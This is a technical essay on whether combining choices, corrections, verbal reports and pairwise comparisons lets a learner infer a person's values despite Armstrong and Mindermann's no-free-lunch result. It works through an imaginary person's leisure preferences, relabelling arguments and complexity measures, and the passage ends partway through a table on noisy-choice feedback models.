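# Whether combining several kinds of evidence escapes the no-free-lunch result on inferring human values

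## The problem of learning values when the bias in the evidence is unknown

Value learning means working out what a person wants from evidence about them, usually so that a machine can act on it. Its best-known technical form is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted a possible model of human and animal learning and a way to give an artificial agent a reward function that would let it behave successfully.

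To infer reward from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how people turn wants into actions. Most methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random errors. Real people also make systematic errors. For example, they procrastinate, and irrelevant numbers influence how much they will pay. If these errors are not known in advance, the learner has to infer both the wants and the errors from data that show only their combined effect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. An obvious response is to add other kinds of evidence that contain different kinds of error.

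### Ana and her four channels

Ana is an imaginary person who can choose from a hundred leisure activities, such as choir practice and lake swimming, and she either values each one or does not. A software assistant plans her free time and records her choices (which activities she takes up when offered), her corrections (how she changes a schedule it has drafted), her verbal reports (how she answers its questions) and her pairwise comparisons (which of two activities she picks when shown both). Any of these could mislead the assistant. She may skip activities that start unpleasantly, leave a poor booking in place because editing the schedule is a chore, exaggerate her interest in opera because it sounds cultured, or favour whichever option is listed first.

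Ana's values are what she wants, written as a reward function R that scores outcomes or actions. In the simple version used here, R gives +1 for taking up an activity she values, −1 for taking up one she does not value, and 0 for skipping an activity. There are 2^100 such functions, about 1.3 × 10^30. An evidence channel is one kind of data about a person's values, so Ana has four. A bias model is the rule that turns her values into the data of one channel, including any errors. The rule still counts as a bias model if it produces no errors.

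Values are identifiable when unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave exactly one candidate for R. If two candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well, collecting more data won't help distinguish them.

Scoring activities with plus and minus signs is a contested modelling choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the term "human values" is notoriously imprecise, and the dominant way of making it precise is to treat values as preferences, reward or utility. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a utility function keeps only the end result of a person's reasoning about what matters and drops the reasons. Ana may value the choir because a friend sings in it, but a score of +1 doesn't record that reason. Here, though, the simplification makes the learner's task easier, because there are only a hundred signs to find.

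### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with an environment with a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, but no reward. A policy π assigns an action to every state. For Ana, a state might be "choir practice is on offer on Thursday evening", and the actions are to go or to stay away. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. It is the bias model of the choice channel, and it represents all of Ana's rationality and irrationality. If Ana's behaviour is the policy π, any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is compatible with it.

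They also give the learner a large advantage, because it knows the environment and knows π in every state. It can already predict everything Ana will do, so watching her for another year would add nothing. It still has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that for any planner, and any policy that planner can produce, some reward function leads the planner to produce that policy. Observing a policy therefore puts no restriction on R and very little on p.

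A complete record of Ana's choices is consistent with all 2^100 patterns of signs, including the one in which she dislikes everything she does. The same problem arises in probabilistic terms, because the likelihood of her behaviour given R is a sum over planners, Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), which can't be computed without P(p), a prior over ways of being irrational.

When the bias model is unknown, excluding a planner that ignores its input requires an assumption about how people work, even if such a planner looks like a cheat. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, and compare the gap they fill to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

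### Three degenerate pairs, worked on two choices

Suppose that Ana goes to choir practice on Thursday and turns down a swim in the lake on Saturday, although she values both. She skips the swim because she gives more weight to the cold first minute than to the pleasant hour after it. The true pair is then a reward function that gives +1 to both activities and a planner that picks the higher score except when an activity starts unpleasantly.

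Armstrong and Mindermann build three rival pairs of planner and reward function from the policy alone. The first pairs the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere, so Ana acts by rote and wants nothing. The second pairs the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ana does in each state and 0 to anything else. This makes her perfectly rational, and she wants even what we would call her mistakes, such as staying out of the lake. The third pairs the anti-greedy planner, which always takes the lowest-scoring action, with the negative of that same reward function, so Ana consistently fails at everything she attempts.

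| Pair | Choir: go / stay away | Swim: go / stay away | What an assistant that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, true planner | +1 / 0 | +1 / 0 | Books both |
| Zero reward, indifferent planner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything; all schedules tie |
| Reward for whatever she did, greedy planner | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Books the choir, leaves out the swim |
| Negative of that reward, anti-greedy planner | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Drops the choir, books the swim |
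| True values and true planner, both negated | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Drops both |

Every row predicts the same two choices. The anti-greedy row even gets the swim right, by accident, because skipping it was a mistake.

The bottom row comes from a general method. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function R the way p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), so the reversed pair is compatible whenever the original is. A relabelling replaces the values with others and adjusts the bias model so that all predictions stay the same, and reversing good and bad is the simplest example.

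### What the wrong reward function can cost

An assistant has to plan Ana's week whether or not it has found R. The usual measure of how badly it might do is regret, which is the value of the best possible schedule under her true R minus the value of the schedule the assistant made. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a related problem in which an agent observes a reward signal that sensor faults, bugs or tampering may have distorted. Its example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits to its maximum reading in the shower. The robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. The unknown corruption function in this problem plays the same role as Ana's unknown bias model.

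"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if no form of corruption can be ruled out, then for every policy there is some true reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have. The proof pairs each world, with true rewards between 0 and 1, with a mirror world where the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent's observations are identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and because its two true rewards at each step add up to 1, its totals over t steps add up to t. Its two regrets then add up to the gap between the best and worst attainable totals, so the larger regret is at least half that gap.

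Suppose Ana values forty of the hundred activities. The best plan books exactly those and scores 40. An assistant that works from the reversed signs books the other sixty and scores −60, for a regret of 100, the maximum possible. An assistant that tosses a fair coin for each activity has an expected score of −10, for an expected regret of 50. That expected regret is the same whatever Ana's values are, so coin-tossing meets the bound exactly, and no other method using the same evidence can guarantee less. A later theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also gives one half, for the related reason that no policy can optimise both a typical reward function and its inverse.

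This bound covers the worst case and does not give the probability of that case. Anyone who finds it absurd to describe Ana as having reversed values already holds a prior over bias models, but the bound applies to a learner without one. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption leaves effectively no connection between the observed reward and the true one.

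### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A preference for simple hypotheses is usually enough to overcome results of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that it is not enough here, because Ana's true values combined with a few known human biases do not give a shorter description than a planner that copies her every quirk by rote. One referee, whose report NeurIPS (2018) published alongside the paper, wrote that the regret theorem was already Everitt's and that the novelty lay in the part on simplicity.

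Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A very short program can compute π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair can be built from π with a few more instructions. The first combines a planner that ignores its input and outputs π with a zero reward. The greedy pair combines a reward function that checks whether an action matches π with a planner that searches for the maximum. Changing the sign in both parts gives the anti-greedy pair. The degenerate pairs, which only copy π, are therefore nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.

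Proposition 7 shows that the three degenerate pairs each have complexity within a constant c of the lowest complexity of any compatible pair. Proposition 8 shows that a compatible pair (p, R) and its reversal (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c.

Both propositions depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes Ana's true pair and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "c-reasonable" language, one in which the handful of operations just described add at most c to a pair's length, for some intuitively small c. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The same NeurIPS referee, commenting on an earlier draft, objected that its constant might be large, in which case "among the simplest" would include a great many pairs. The objection has some merit, because under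 a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, a gap of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. Pairs of comparable complexity can therefore have very different probabilities. But Proposition 8 leaves open the direction of the gap. Searching for a minimum takes about as much code as searching for a maximum, and a learner that decided by those few bits would be basing all hundred of Ana's signs on an accident of notation.

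Theorem 1, the compatibility of the degenerate pairs and the regret bound hold without any such proviso. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they describe their case for this as mostly qualitative. A pair that humans would accept has to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and an acceptable pair would have to reproduce such differences. It also has to define what counts as an error, but people disagree about that and change their minds. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a standard puzzle about choosing between gambles, their answers differed, and some changed their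 answers after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have tried for centuries without finding a simple procedure for splitting behaviour into aims and errors.

These considerations support the conjecture but do not prove it. They show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than π, which is also complex. If Ana's brain computed her choices by applying a fixed set of biases to a set of values, the shortest program for her behaviour might use that same pair. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the facts about bias are information beyond what the policy contains, which is plausible but unproved. The reversal result does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be at most c more complex.

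Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. One could penalise a pair for running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as π itself, so it would avoid the penalty. The greedy planner would be slow because it has to run π once for every available action, unless planners can read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut, a case for which Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be of similar length excludes the three standard pairs but allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the rest. It is less certain how far any of this applies in practice. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In introducing it, the researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov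 complexity, and he takes it as only suggestive for the regularisation techniques that machine learning uses to favour simple models.

A commenter on that post objected that a few obvious constraints would be enough, such as requiring that a person's behaviour serve R much better than random behaviour would. Armstrong replied that each constraint removes some candidates but leaves an enormous number, and that adding enough constraints to rule out all the wrong ones amounts to writing the right reward function by hand. Neither claimed that values could be learned without assumptions, but they disagreed about how many are needed.

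### The milder ambiguity with a rational demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning has a much older and much less serious identifiability problem than this one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a demonstrator who acts optimally and a learner who knows it. Part of the ambiguity that remains is only in the scale and zero point of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to exactly the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set the learner reports. The rest arises because the learner has watched the demonstrator in only one environment. In their maze example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care somewhat about a square y and pass through it when y lies on a shortest route.

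Moving the walls settles the question, because in another maze, where x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, the agent heads for y. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose environments freely can recover the rewards of d states to within ε, apart from units, with a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering direct choices, then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two and adjusts the odds by binary search. In their simulations on ten-by-ten mazes, with a top reward of 10, the best method that used only one maze had an error above 5.

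If Ana were rational, the assistant could learn her ranking in much the same way, by asking her to choose between the swim and an empty afternoon, then between the swim and the choir.

Later work refines this picture but keeps its premise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both explain that if the demonstrator follows a known rule of noisy optimality in one fixed environment, observation determines the reward function up to a "potential", a term that shifts reward between earlier and later states without changing behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to find a reward function that preserves the players' strategic behaviour, but its method still assumes that the players are approximately optimal.

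What can be inferred about people's values depends heavily on the rule assumed to link those values to their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows this for people who are still learning what works for them. If the model assumes only that a person's average shortfall against the best policy becomes negligible over time, one can recover the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about how the other actions rank. If it assumes instead that the person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, a rule called Boltzmann rationality, one can bound the error in the estimated reward function. A good fit does not confirm the rule, because any policy that gives every action some chance fits a standard noisy-optimality model under some reward function, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a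 Few Regressions* (2025) notes. If people do not behave as the model assumes, that reward function may not be theirs. Applied work often leaves the assumption unstated. According to *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers commonly treat an inverted choice as noise without investigating it from the person's perspective.

When the bias model is unknown, adding more environments brings no comparable benefit. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is already given what Ana would do in every state. A new kind of situation adds actions to that list, and the indifferent planner reproduces the longer list.

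### The proposal to combine channels

So far the assistant has used only Ana's choices, not the other three channels. The dread of cold water that keeps her out of the lake on Saturday presumably has little effect on her answer when the assistant asks about swimming over lunch on Tuesday. Her wish to sound cultured affects what she says about the opera, but may not affect whether she quietly deletes an opera booking from her schedule. If the channels err in different places, a disagreement between them should expose an error that no single channel could reveal, and the assistant would seem to have good grounds for trusting an answer on which all four agree.

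Everitt and colleagues give this idea some support, finding that richer data can sometimes deal completely with systematic sensory errors. Their positive results assume that some states are known to be free of corruption and that there is a limit on how many of the others it affects. The proposal for Ana has no such guarantee. It supposes that her choices, corrections, reports and comparisons have different biases, and that these differences make it possible to infer her values even though nobody knows what any of the biases are.

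## Why adding choices, comparisons, corrections and verbal reports leaves the result standing

Ana's four channels may well have different biases, as the proposal to combine them supposes. But if the assistant knows nothing else about how they go wrong, the four together still leave all 2^100 patterns of signs as candidates, just as her choices alone did. Three arguments lead to this result. The first two, which merge the channels or treat them one by one, are easy to dismiss as tricks because they use bias models that ignore Ana's values. The third, the relabelling argument, works even if every channel responds to her values.

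### Merging the channels into one policy

The merging argument starts from the fact that answering a question, deleting a booking and picking one of two activities on a screen are all things Ana does.

1. Every entry in every channel records how Ana acted in some situation.
2. A policy assigns an action to every situation, so a single policy can cover being offered an activity, seeing a draft schedule, hearing a question and seeing a pair of options.
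3. Theorem 1 holds for every policy, whatever the situations and actions are.
4. So for every reward function R there is a planner that turns R into this larger policy.

The larger policy is still small. It has 10,200 entries: 100 for offers, 100 for drafted bookings, 100 for questions about whether she likes an activity, and 9,900 for comparisons. Each of the 4,950 pairs needs two entries because she may answer differently when the order changes. A planner that stores these responses and ignores R is compatible with any values.

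A table of situations and responses can capture conversation, even though an answer may depend on what came before. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state in their framework can include the whole history. If Ana's answer about the opera depends on what the assistant asked last week, then last week's question is part of the situation.

A better objection is that merging the channels into a single planner removes the distinction between a person's reports and her choices. Several channels were attractive because they offered the hope of checking one against the other.

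### A separate bias model for each channel

The channel-by-channel argument gives each channel i, from 1 to n, its own data Dᵢ and bias model bᵢ. A set of values R and bias models fits the evidence if bᵢ(R) = Dᵢ for every channel. The argument assumes that any function from values to data is a possible bias model, and that no assumption ties one channel's bias model to another's. Then any R can fit the evidence, because each bᵢ can be the rule that returns Dᵢ whatever Ana's values are. This is Theorem 1 applied n times, and it holds for any n because each new channel adds an unknown bias model that can fit the new data.

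The same thing happens with probabilities. One can combine two sources of evidence about a hidden quantity by multiplying their likelihoods (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), but each likelihood P(Dᵢ | R) still depends on a prior over bias models, as it did for choices alone.

A uniform prior over bias models does not help. Suppose a channel gives one yes or no for each of the 100 activities, so there are 2^100 possible data sets. A bias model without random errors is a function from the 2^100 patterns of values to those data sets. For any R, exactly one in 2^100 of these functions returns the data the assistant saw. If the assistant gives all of them equal weight, the likelihood is therefore 2^−100 for every R, and its beliefs about her values do not change. Adding channels, each with its own uniform prior, only multiplies this likelihood by a constant that is the same for every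 R.

Disagreements between channels are less useful than they seem, because the assistant can't tell which channel is wrong. If Ana says she loves the opera but turns it down whenever she has the chance, her reports and her choices can't both match a fixed value, but the error could be in one or both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues study a related case, in which two reward functions learned from different sources conflict because the model behind one or both is wrong. They propose retreating to a broader distribution over reward functions. This sensibly limits the damage, but it leaves the assistant less certain about R than either source did.

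The channel-by-channel argument is vulnerable because its bias models describe someone who would say and do the same things whatever she wanted. A critic can require every channel to be informative, meaning that at least some differences in her values would change its data. A stricter critic can require that different values always produce different data, so that anyone who knew how her values produced the data could work backwards to the values. Either requirement excludes every bias model used so far in this section.

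### Relabelling the values

Let g be a one-to-one map on values: it turns each pattern of signs into a pattern of signs, and never turns two different patterns into the same one. Its inverse, g⁻¹, undoes the change. Suppose that Ana's true values are R and that her true bias models are b₁ to bₙ. Now replace R with g(R), and replace each bᵢ with bᵢ ∘ g⁻¹, the rule that first undoes g and then applies bᵢ. For every channel,

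(bᵢ ∘ g⁻¹)(g(R)) = bᵢ(R) = Dᵢ.

The new values and the new bias models predict exactly the same data as the true ones, in all channels at once. If a channel contains random errors, bᵢ(R) is a probability distribution over data instead of a single dataset, and the predictions still match.

This argument still holds if every channel must be informative. Because g is one-to-one, bᵢ ∘ g⁻¹ can produce exactly the same outputs as bᵢ, and it gives different data for different values if bᵢ does. The requirement therefore doesn't rule out the relabelled bias models.

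Adding these kinds of evidence also leaves no fewer candidates than before. The maps that reverse the signs of some set of activities and leave the rest alone are enough to show this. There are 2^100 such sets, and for any rival pattern, reversing the signs in exactly one of them turns Ana's true pattern into that rival.

Reversing all the signs is the easiest case to work through. Suppose Ana values choir practice and lake swimming but not opera or karaoke. She avoids activities that start unpleasantly, says yes to anything that sounds cultured and prefers the first option on a list. She edits only the first page of her draft schedule, and the karaoke booking is on the second.

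| Channel | What the assistant records | Bias model with her true values | Bias model with all signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Takes up choir; skips swim, opera and karaoke | Takes up what she values, unless it starts unpleasantly | Takes up what she does not value, unless it starts unpleasantly |
| Corrections | Deletes opera; keeps choir, swim and karaoke | Deletes what she does not value, if it is on the first page | Deletes what she values, if it is on the first page |
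| Verbal reports | Yes to choir, swim and opera; no to karaoke | Says yes to what she values and to anything cultured | Says yes to what she does not value and to anything cultured |
| Comparisons | Swim over opera; choir over swim when choir comes first | Picks the higher score, or the first option if they tie | Picks the lower score, or the first option if they tie |

Both sets of bias models predict every entry and contain the same quirks. They differ only in whether each channel follows her values or reverses them. If the assistant took a majority vote among her choices, corrections and reports, it would conclude that she values choir and swimming but not opera or karaoke. That conclusion is right about all four activities if the channels follow her values and wrong about all four if they reverse them.

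The earlier bound on regret also still applies, because the true and the reversed signs fit all the evidence equally well. Even with unlimited data from all four channels, tossing a coin still gives the best guarantee available.

Some relabellings are hard to believe, such as one in which a person seeks out what she does not value and tells everyone that she loves it. But others produce rival explanations that people argue about in ordinary life. If we reverse only the sign for opera, Ana now values it. Her reports are then accurate, and her choices, corrections and comparisons are mistaken, perhaps because she is too tired after work to do what she would most enjoy. Her friends might disagree for years about whether she is too tired for opera or claims to love it out of snobbery.

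A similar doubt affects the money pump, a classic demonstration of irrationality in which someone trades A for B, B for C and C for A again, paying a little each time. A reader commenting on *Normative assumptions*, an online essay about telling biases from values, points out that these trades could be rational for someone who enjoyed making them. The reader thinks we call the behaviour a bias because it isn't the sort of thing people care about, which is a claim about human psychology that the record of trades does not contain.

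### Which assumptions can break the tie

Relabelling gives a test for any proposed set of assumptions about values and bias models. Suppose a map g changes Ana's true values, and the assumptions still hold after g relabels everything. Then the true values and the relabelled ones both satisfy the assumptions and both fit the data, so the assumptions cannot identify her values even with unlimited data.

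The original proposal assumed that different channels have different biases, and that assumption fails this test. If b₁ and b₂ are different functions, then b₁ ∘ g⁻¹ and b₂ ∘ g⁻¹ are different too, whatever g is. Any condition that only compares bias models with one another, or only measures how much information they carry, also fails. A channel carries as much information about the relabelled values as about Ana's true ones.

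Some assumptions exclude most relabellings but not all of them. Suppose a channel gives one answer per activity, without random errors, and the answer depends on Ana's values by the same rule for every activity. If the channel is informative, she must say yes either to exactly the activities she values or to exactly those she does not value. This reduces 2^100 candidates to two, the recorded pattern and its reverse. Reversing only a few signs would require the rule to change from one activity to another, but reversing all of them would not. The same-rule assumption is untrue of Ana's real channels, where cold water and culture make a difference.

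An assumption about the values alone can have the opposite effect. Knowing that Ana values exactly forty activities rules out total reversal, which would give her sixty. But about 1.4 × 10^28 patterns with forty positive signs remain, and relabelling can turn any of them into any other. In the imagined channel, the two assumptions together identify her values, because only one of the two remaining patterns has forty positive signs.

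Passing the test does not guarantee success, because the test only detects alternatives that arise by relabelling. A set of assumptions could exclude all of those and still allow some other combination of values and bias models that fits the data, such as one in which a channel does not depend on her values.

Some relabellings are harmless, such as a change in the scale of graded rewards. Reversal is a problem because it changes what the assistant should do.

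### The objection that words state values outright

Relabelling applies to verbal reports as much as to anything else Ana does, even though "I love swimming in the lake" states a value and her choices only hint at her values. LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. If he is right, an assistant that only watched Ana could never serve her reliably, but it would not follow that listening to her as well is enough.

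To turn Ana's sentence into a plus sign, the assistant has to know what she means by her words, whether she is sincere and whether she is right about herself. All three belong to the bias model of the report channel. Her enthusiasm for opera is insincere. She might also say sincerely that she loves long hikes, having forgotten how miserable she was on the last one. If she calls an evening at the theatre "interesting", she may mean that she enjoyed it or that she would rather not go again.

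Formal methods for learning from language specify in advance what utterances mean. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of feedback as choices, includes a "grounding" function that links each utterance to the behaviour it describes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same framework to six kinds of feedback and specifies a grounding function for each. This is a reasonable way to build a system, but the grounding function is an assumption about the channel, and the original proposal was supposed to work without such assumptions.

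The assistant could also ask Ana about her biases. Suppose she says, "I do want to swim, I'm just a coward about cold water." Her answer addresses how to divide her behaviour into a value and a mistake, which the behaviour itself leaves open. If she is right, her answer rules out the rival explanation that she simply dislikes the lake.

*Normative assumptions* considers a systematic version of this idea, in which people label statements as lies or partial truths and a machine learns to discount similar ones. It objects that these labels are just more human answers. If "I am not racist" can mislead, so can "I am telling the truth in the previous statement." Having other people do the labelling doesn't remove the difficulty, because their statements are biased too. If Ana's sister tells the assistant which of Ana's answers to trust, the sister's opinion is a fifth channel with its own unknown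 bias model, and the relabelling argument covers it along with the other four.

Someone who trusts words has a stronger reply. Millions of people besides Ana use the word "love", mostly about things they seek out, pay for and smile at. To an assistant that had learned English from all of them, a reversed reading would make Ana a very strange speaker, whose "love" means what everyone else calls dislike.

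That counts against reversing only Ana's values, provided the assistant assumes she uses words as other people do, but not against reversing everyone's. If everyone's values are reversed, all speakers use "love" for what they do not value, and they all seek it out and smile at it. The word and the behaviour are both part of the data, which relabelling leaves unchanged, so every correlation between them stays the same.

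The principle of charity resolves the ambiguity by excluding the reversed reading before looking at any data. Philosophers of language use this name for interpreting speakers so that most of what they say is true and most of what they pursue is what they want. Many people will apply it here and feel that a word everyone uses about things they pursue and enjoy must express liking. People probably do interpret one another this way, and an assistant would be foolish not to. The choice of reading also determines what the assistant does, such as whether it books choir practice or cancels it.

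Looking inside a person's head would raise the same issue. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that examining how someone decides can reveal their preferences only if we are confident about what the internal variables stand for. This is the problem of symbol grounding, or how a symbol comes to mean something in the world.

### The objection that a common cause is simpler

Suppose all four channels point to nearly the same forty activities. Most people would look for a common cause, most obviously Ana's values, whereas the channel-by-channel argument treats the match as a coincidence among four separate habits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, for a single channel, a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify the true values. With several channels there is more agreement to explain, so it is worth reconsidering whether simplicity can help.

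The outcome depends on how one measures the complexity of a whole explanation, which consists of R and all the bias models. Joint complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs all of them. Summed complexity adds the lengths of the shortest separate programs for R and for each bias model. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the relevant rule for joint complexity: K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x), up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of K(x, y). K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when x is already available. If y mostly repeats x, that program can copy x and will be short. Joint complexity therefore counts shared information once, while summed complexity counts it every time it appears.

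Rough numbers can illustrate how much this matters, though no program can compute the exact values of K. Suppose the pattern of Ana's signs has no regularities, so storing it takes about 100 bits, and each channel's data contain enough information to reconstruct it. Let r be the total number of bits needed for the four rules that turn the pattern into data, including the quirks about cold water and culture.

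| Explanation | Joint complexity (bits) | Summed complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| True values and true bias models | 100 + r | 100 + r |
| Ana values everything; bias models ignore her values | 100 + r | 400 + r |
| Signs reversed on a random set of activities; bias models adjusted to match | 200 + r | 500 + r |
| All signs reversed; bias models adjusted to match | 100 + r, give or take a few | 100 + r, give or take a few |

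If Ana values everything, R takes almost no space, but each bias model still needs the pattern in the data. Under the joint measure, one program can store the pattern once and use it for all four channels, so an explanation that ignores her values needs no more bits than the true one. Under the summed measure, each of the four bias models has to store its own copy, which adds 300 bits. If the prior halves an explanation's weight for every additional bit, the odds are about 2 × 10^90 to one in favour of the common cause.

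This advantage does not exist for a single channel. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in an appendix that one could measure the length of a single program for the planner and reward function together, or of two separate programs, and that the two measures are very close for their degenerate pairs because one part of each pair is trivial. With n channels, the summed measure adds about 100 × (n − 1) bits to an explanation that ignores her values, so it adds nothing when n is one. The objection is therefore right that several agreeing channels can do something one channel cannot.

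However, the advantage comes from adding the lengths, which the data do not require. Adding them amounts to a prior in which R and each bias model are drawn independently, so anything two bias models have in common is treated as a coincidence and counted in both lengths. Independence seems plausible for some pairs of channels. For example, Ana's dread of cold water has no obvious connection to her preference for the first item on a list. It is less plausible for her reports and corrections, since a wish to please the assistant could affect both, and a shared bias can make them agree just as her values can.

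Even if the assistant accepts the summed measure, it has learned only that one pattern lies behind all four channels. It still has to decide whether the pattern shows what Ana values or what she doesn't value. Reversing the signs in a program means storing the opposite bit for each activity and changing "greater than zero" to "less than zero" in each bias model. Neither change has to make the program longer.

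At worst, reversing R takes one extra instruction, and so does reversing each bias model. Under the summed measure these instructions would add up with each added channel, and with hundreds of channels even one bit each would change the odds greatly. But the programming language would still determine which direction the difference favored, as it does with a single channel. Choosing a language in which "seek" is shorter than "avoid" would be reasonable, because people generally seek what they value, but that choice would build the missing assumption into the language by hand.

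Simplicity does exclude many other relabellings. Reversing the signs on a random set of activities adds a lot of complexity on either measure, because the bias models have to specify which activities they treat differently. A set with a short description adds much less. If the assistant reverses only the activities that sound cultured, each bias model needs at most one extra clause, and one of the models already has a clause about culture. Simplicity is least effective at excluding total reversal and exceptions of this kind, which include the dispute over whether Ana is a snob or too tired for the opera.

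### What several channels can do once something is assumed

All three arguments concern an assistant that has ruled out no bias models, or has ruled them out only by conditions that relabelling preserves. They do not show that extra channels are useless to an assistant that knows more. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair", and hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation.

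*Normative assumptions* is also hopeful about asking people questions, despite its doubts about labelled lies. Its author expects that a definition of human values based on many answers, and answers about answers, would be of some use but fail badly in unusual cases. The essay proposes that people first teach a machine to recognise the emotions and the stories about themselves that they consider important, and only then let it interpret their answers. The author admits that this teaching also consists of human answers, but thinks some ways of using them work better than others.

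An assumption about how often channels are wrong can greatly change how useful extra channels are. Suppose the assistant gets a yes or no for each of the hundred activities from three channels (Ana's choices, corrections and reports), and assumes that each channel is wrong about at most ten activities. Her choices alone then leave about 1.9 × 10^13 possible patterns.

Suppose her corrections disagree with her choices on twenty activities. One of the two channels must be wrong about each of these, so they make at least twenty errors between them, which is also the most the assumption allows. Each channel is therefore wrong about exactly ten of the disputed activities, and both are right about the other eighty. That leaves 184,756 patterns, the number of ways to divide the disputed activities into two groups of ten. If her reports are wrong about ten of the other eighty, those are all the errors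 the assumption allows them, so they must be right about the disputed twenty. The assistant then knows all hundred signs, even though every channel contained errors and it did not know in advance where they were.

Without the limit of ten errors per channel, the same kind of data would have identified nothing, even from four hundred channels. The limit rules out the version with all the signs reversed, because each of the three channels would then be wrong about ninety activities.

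## What combining channels achieves when each channel's bias is known

Limiting each channel to ten errors was enough to find all hundred of Ana's signs in one favourable set of data. Most research on learning from several kinds of feedback makes a much stronger assumption, giving the learner a complete bias model for every channel so that R is the only unknown. Extra channels then help, and one can work out exactly which ambiguities they remove.

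### Feedback as a noisy choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a general recipe for writing such bias models. Whatever a person does, the recipe treats it as picking one option from a set C. The learner may see this set, as when two activities appear on a screen, or may have to imagine it, as with everything Ana could have said. The grounding function, ψ, then maps each option to behaviour that R can score. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person picks option c with probability

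P(c | R, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option maps to several possible behaviours, R(ψ(c)) is their average score. The rationality parameter β sets the amount of noise. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

| Channel | Options | Grounding in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* | A version for Ana |
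|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The two courses of behaviour on show | Each option stands for itself | The choir or the swim |
| Corrections | Every push a person could give a moving robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point | The draft schedule with her edit applied |
| Language | Every instruction the person might give | All behaviours consistent with the instruction, each equally likely | After "no late nights", any schedule that ends by eleven |

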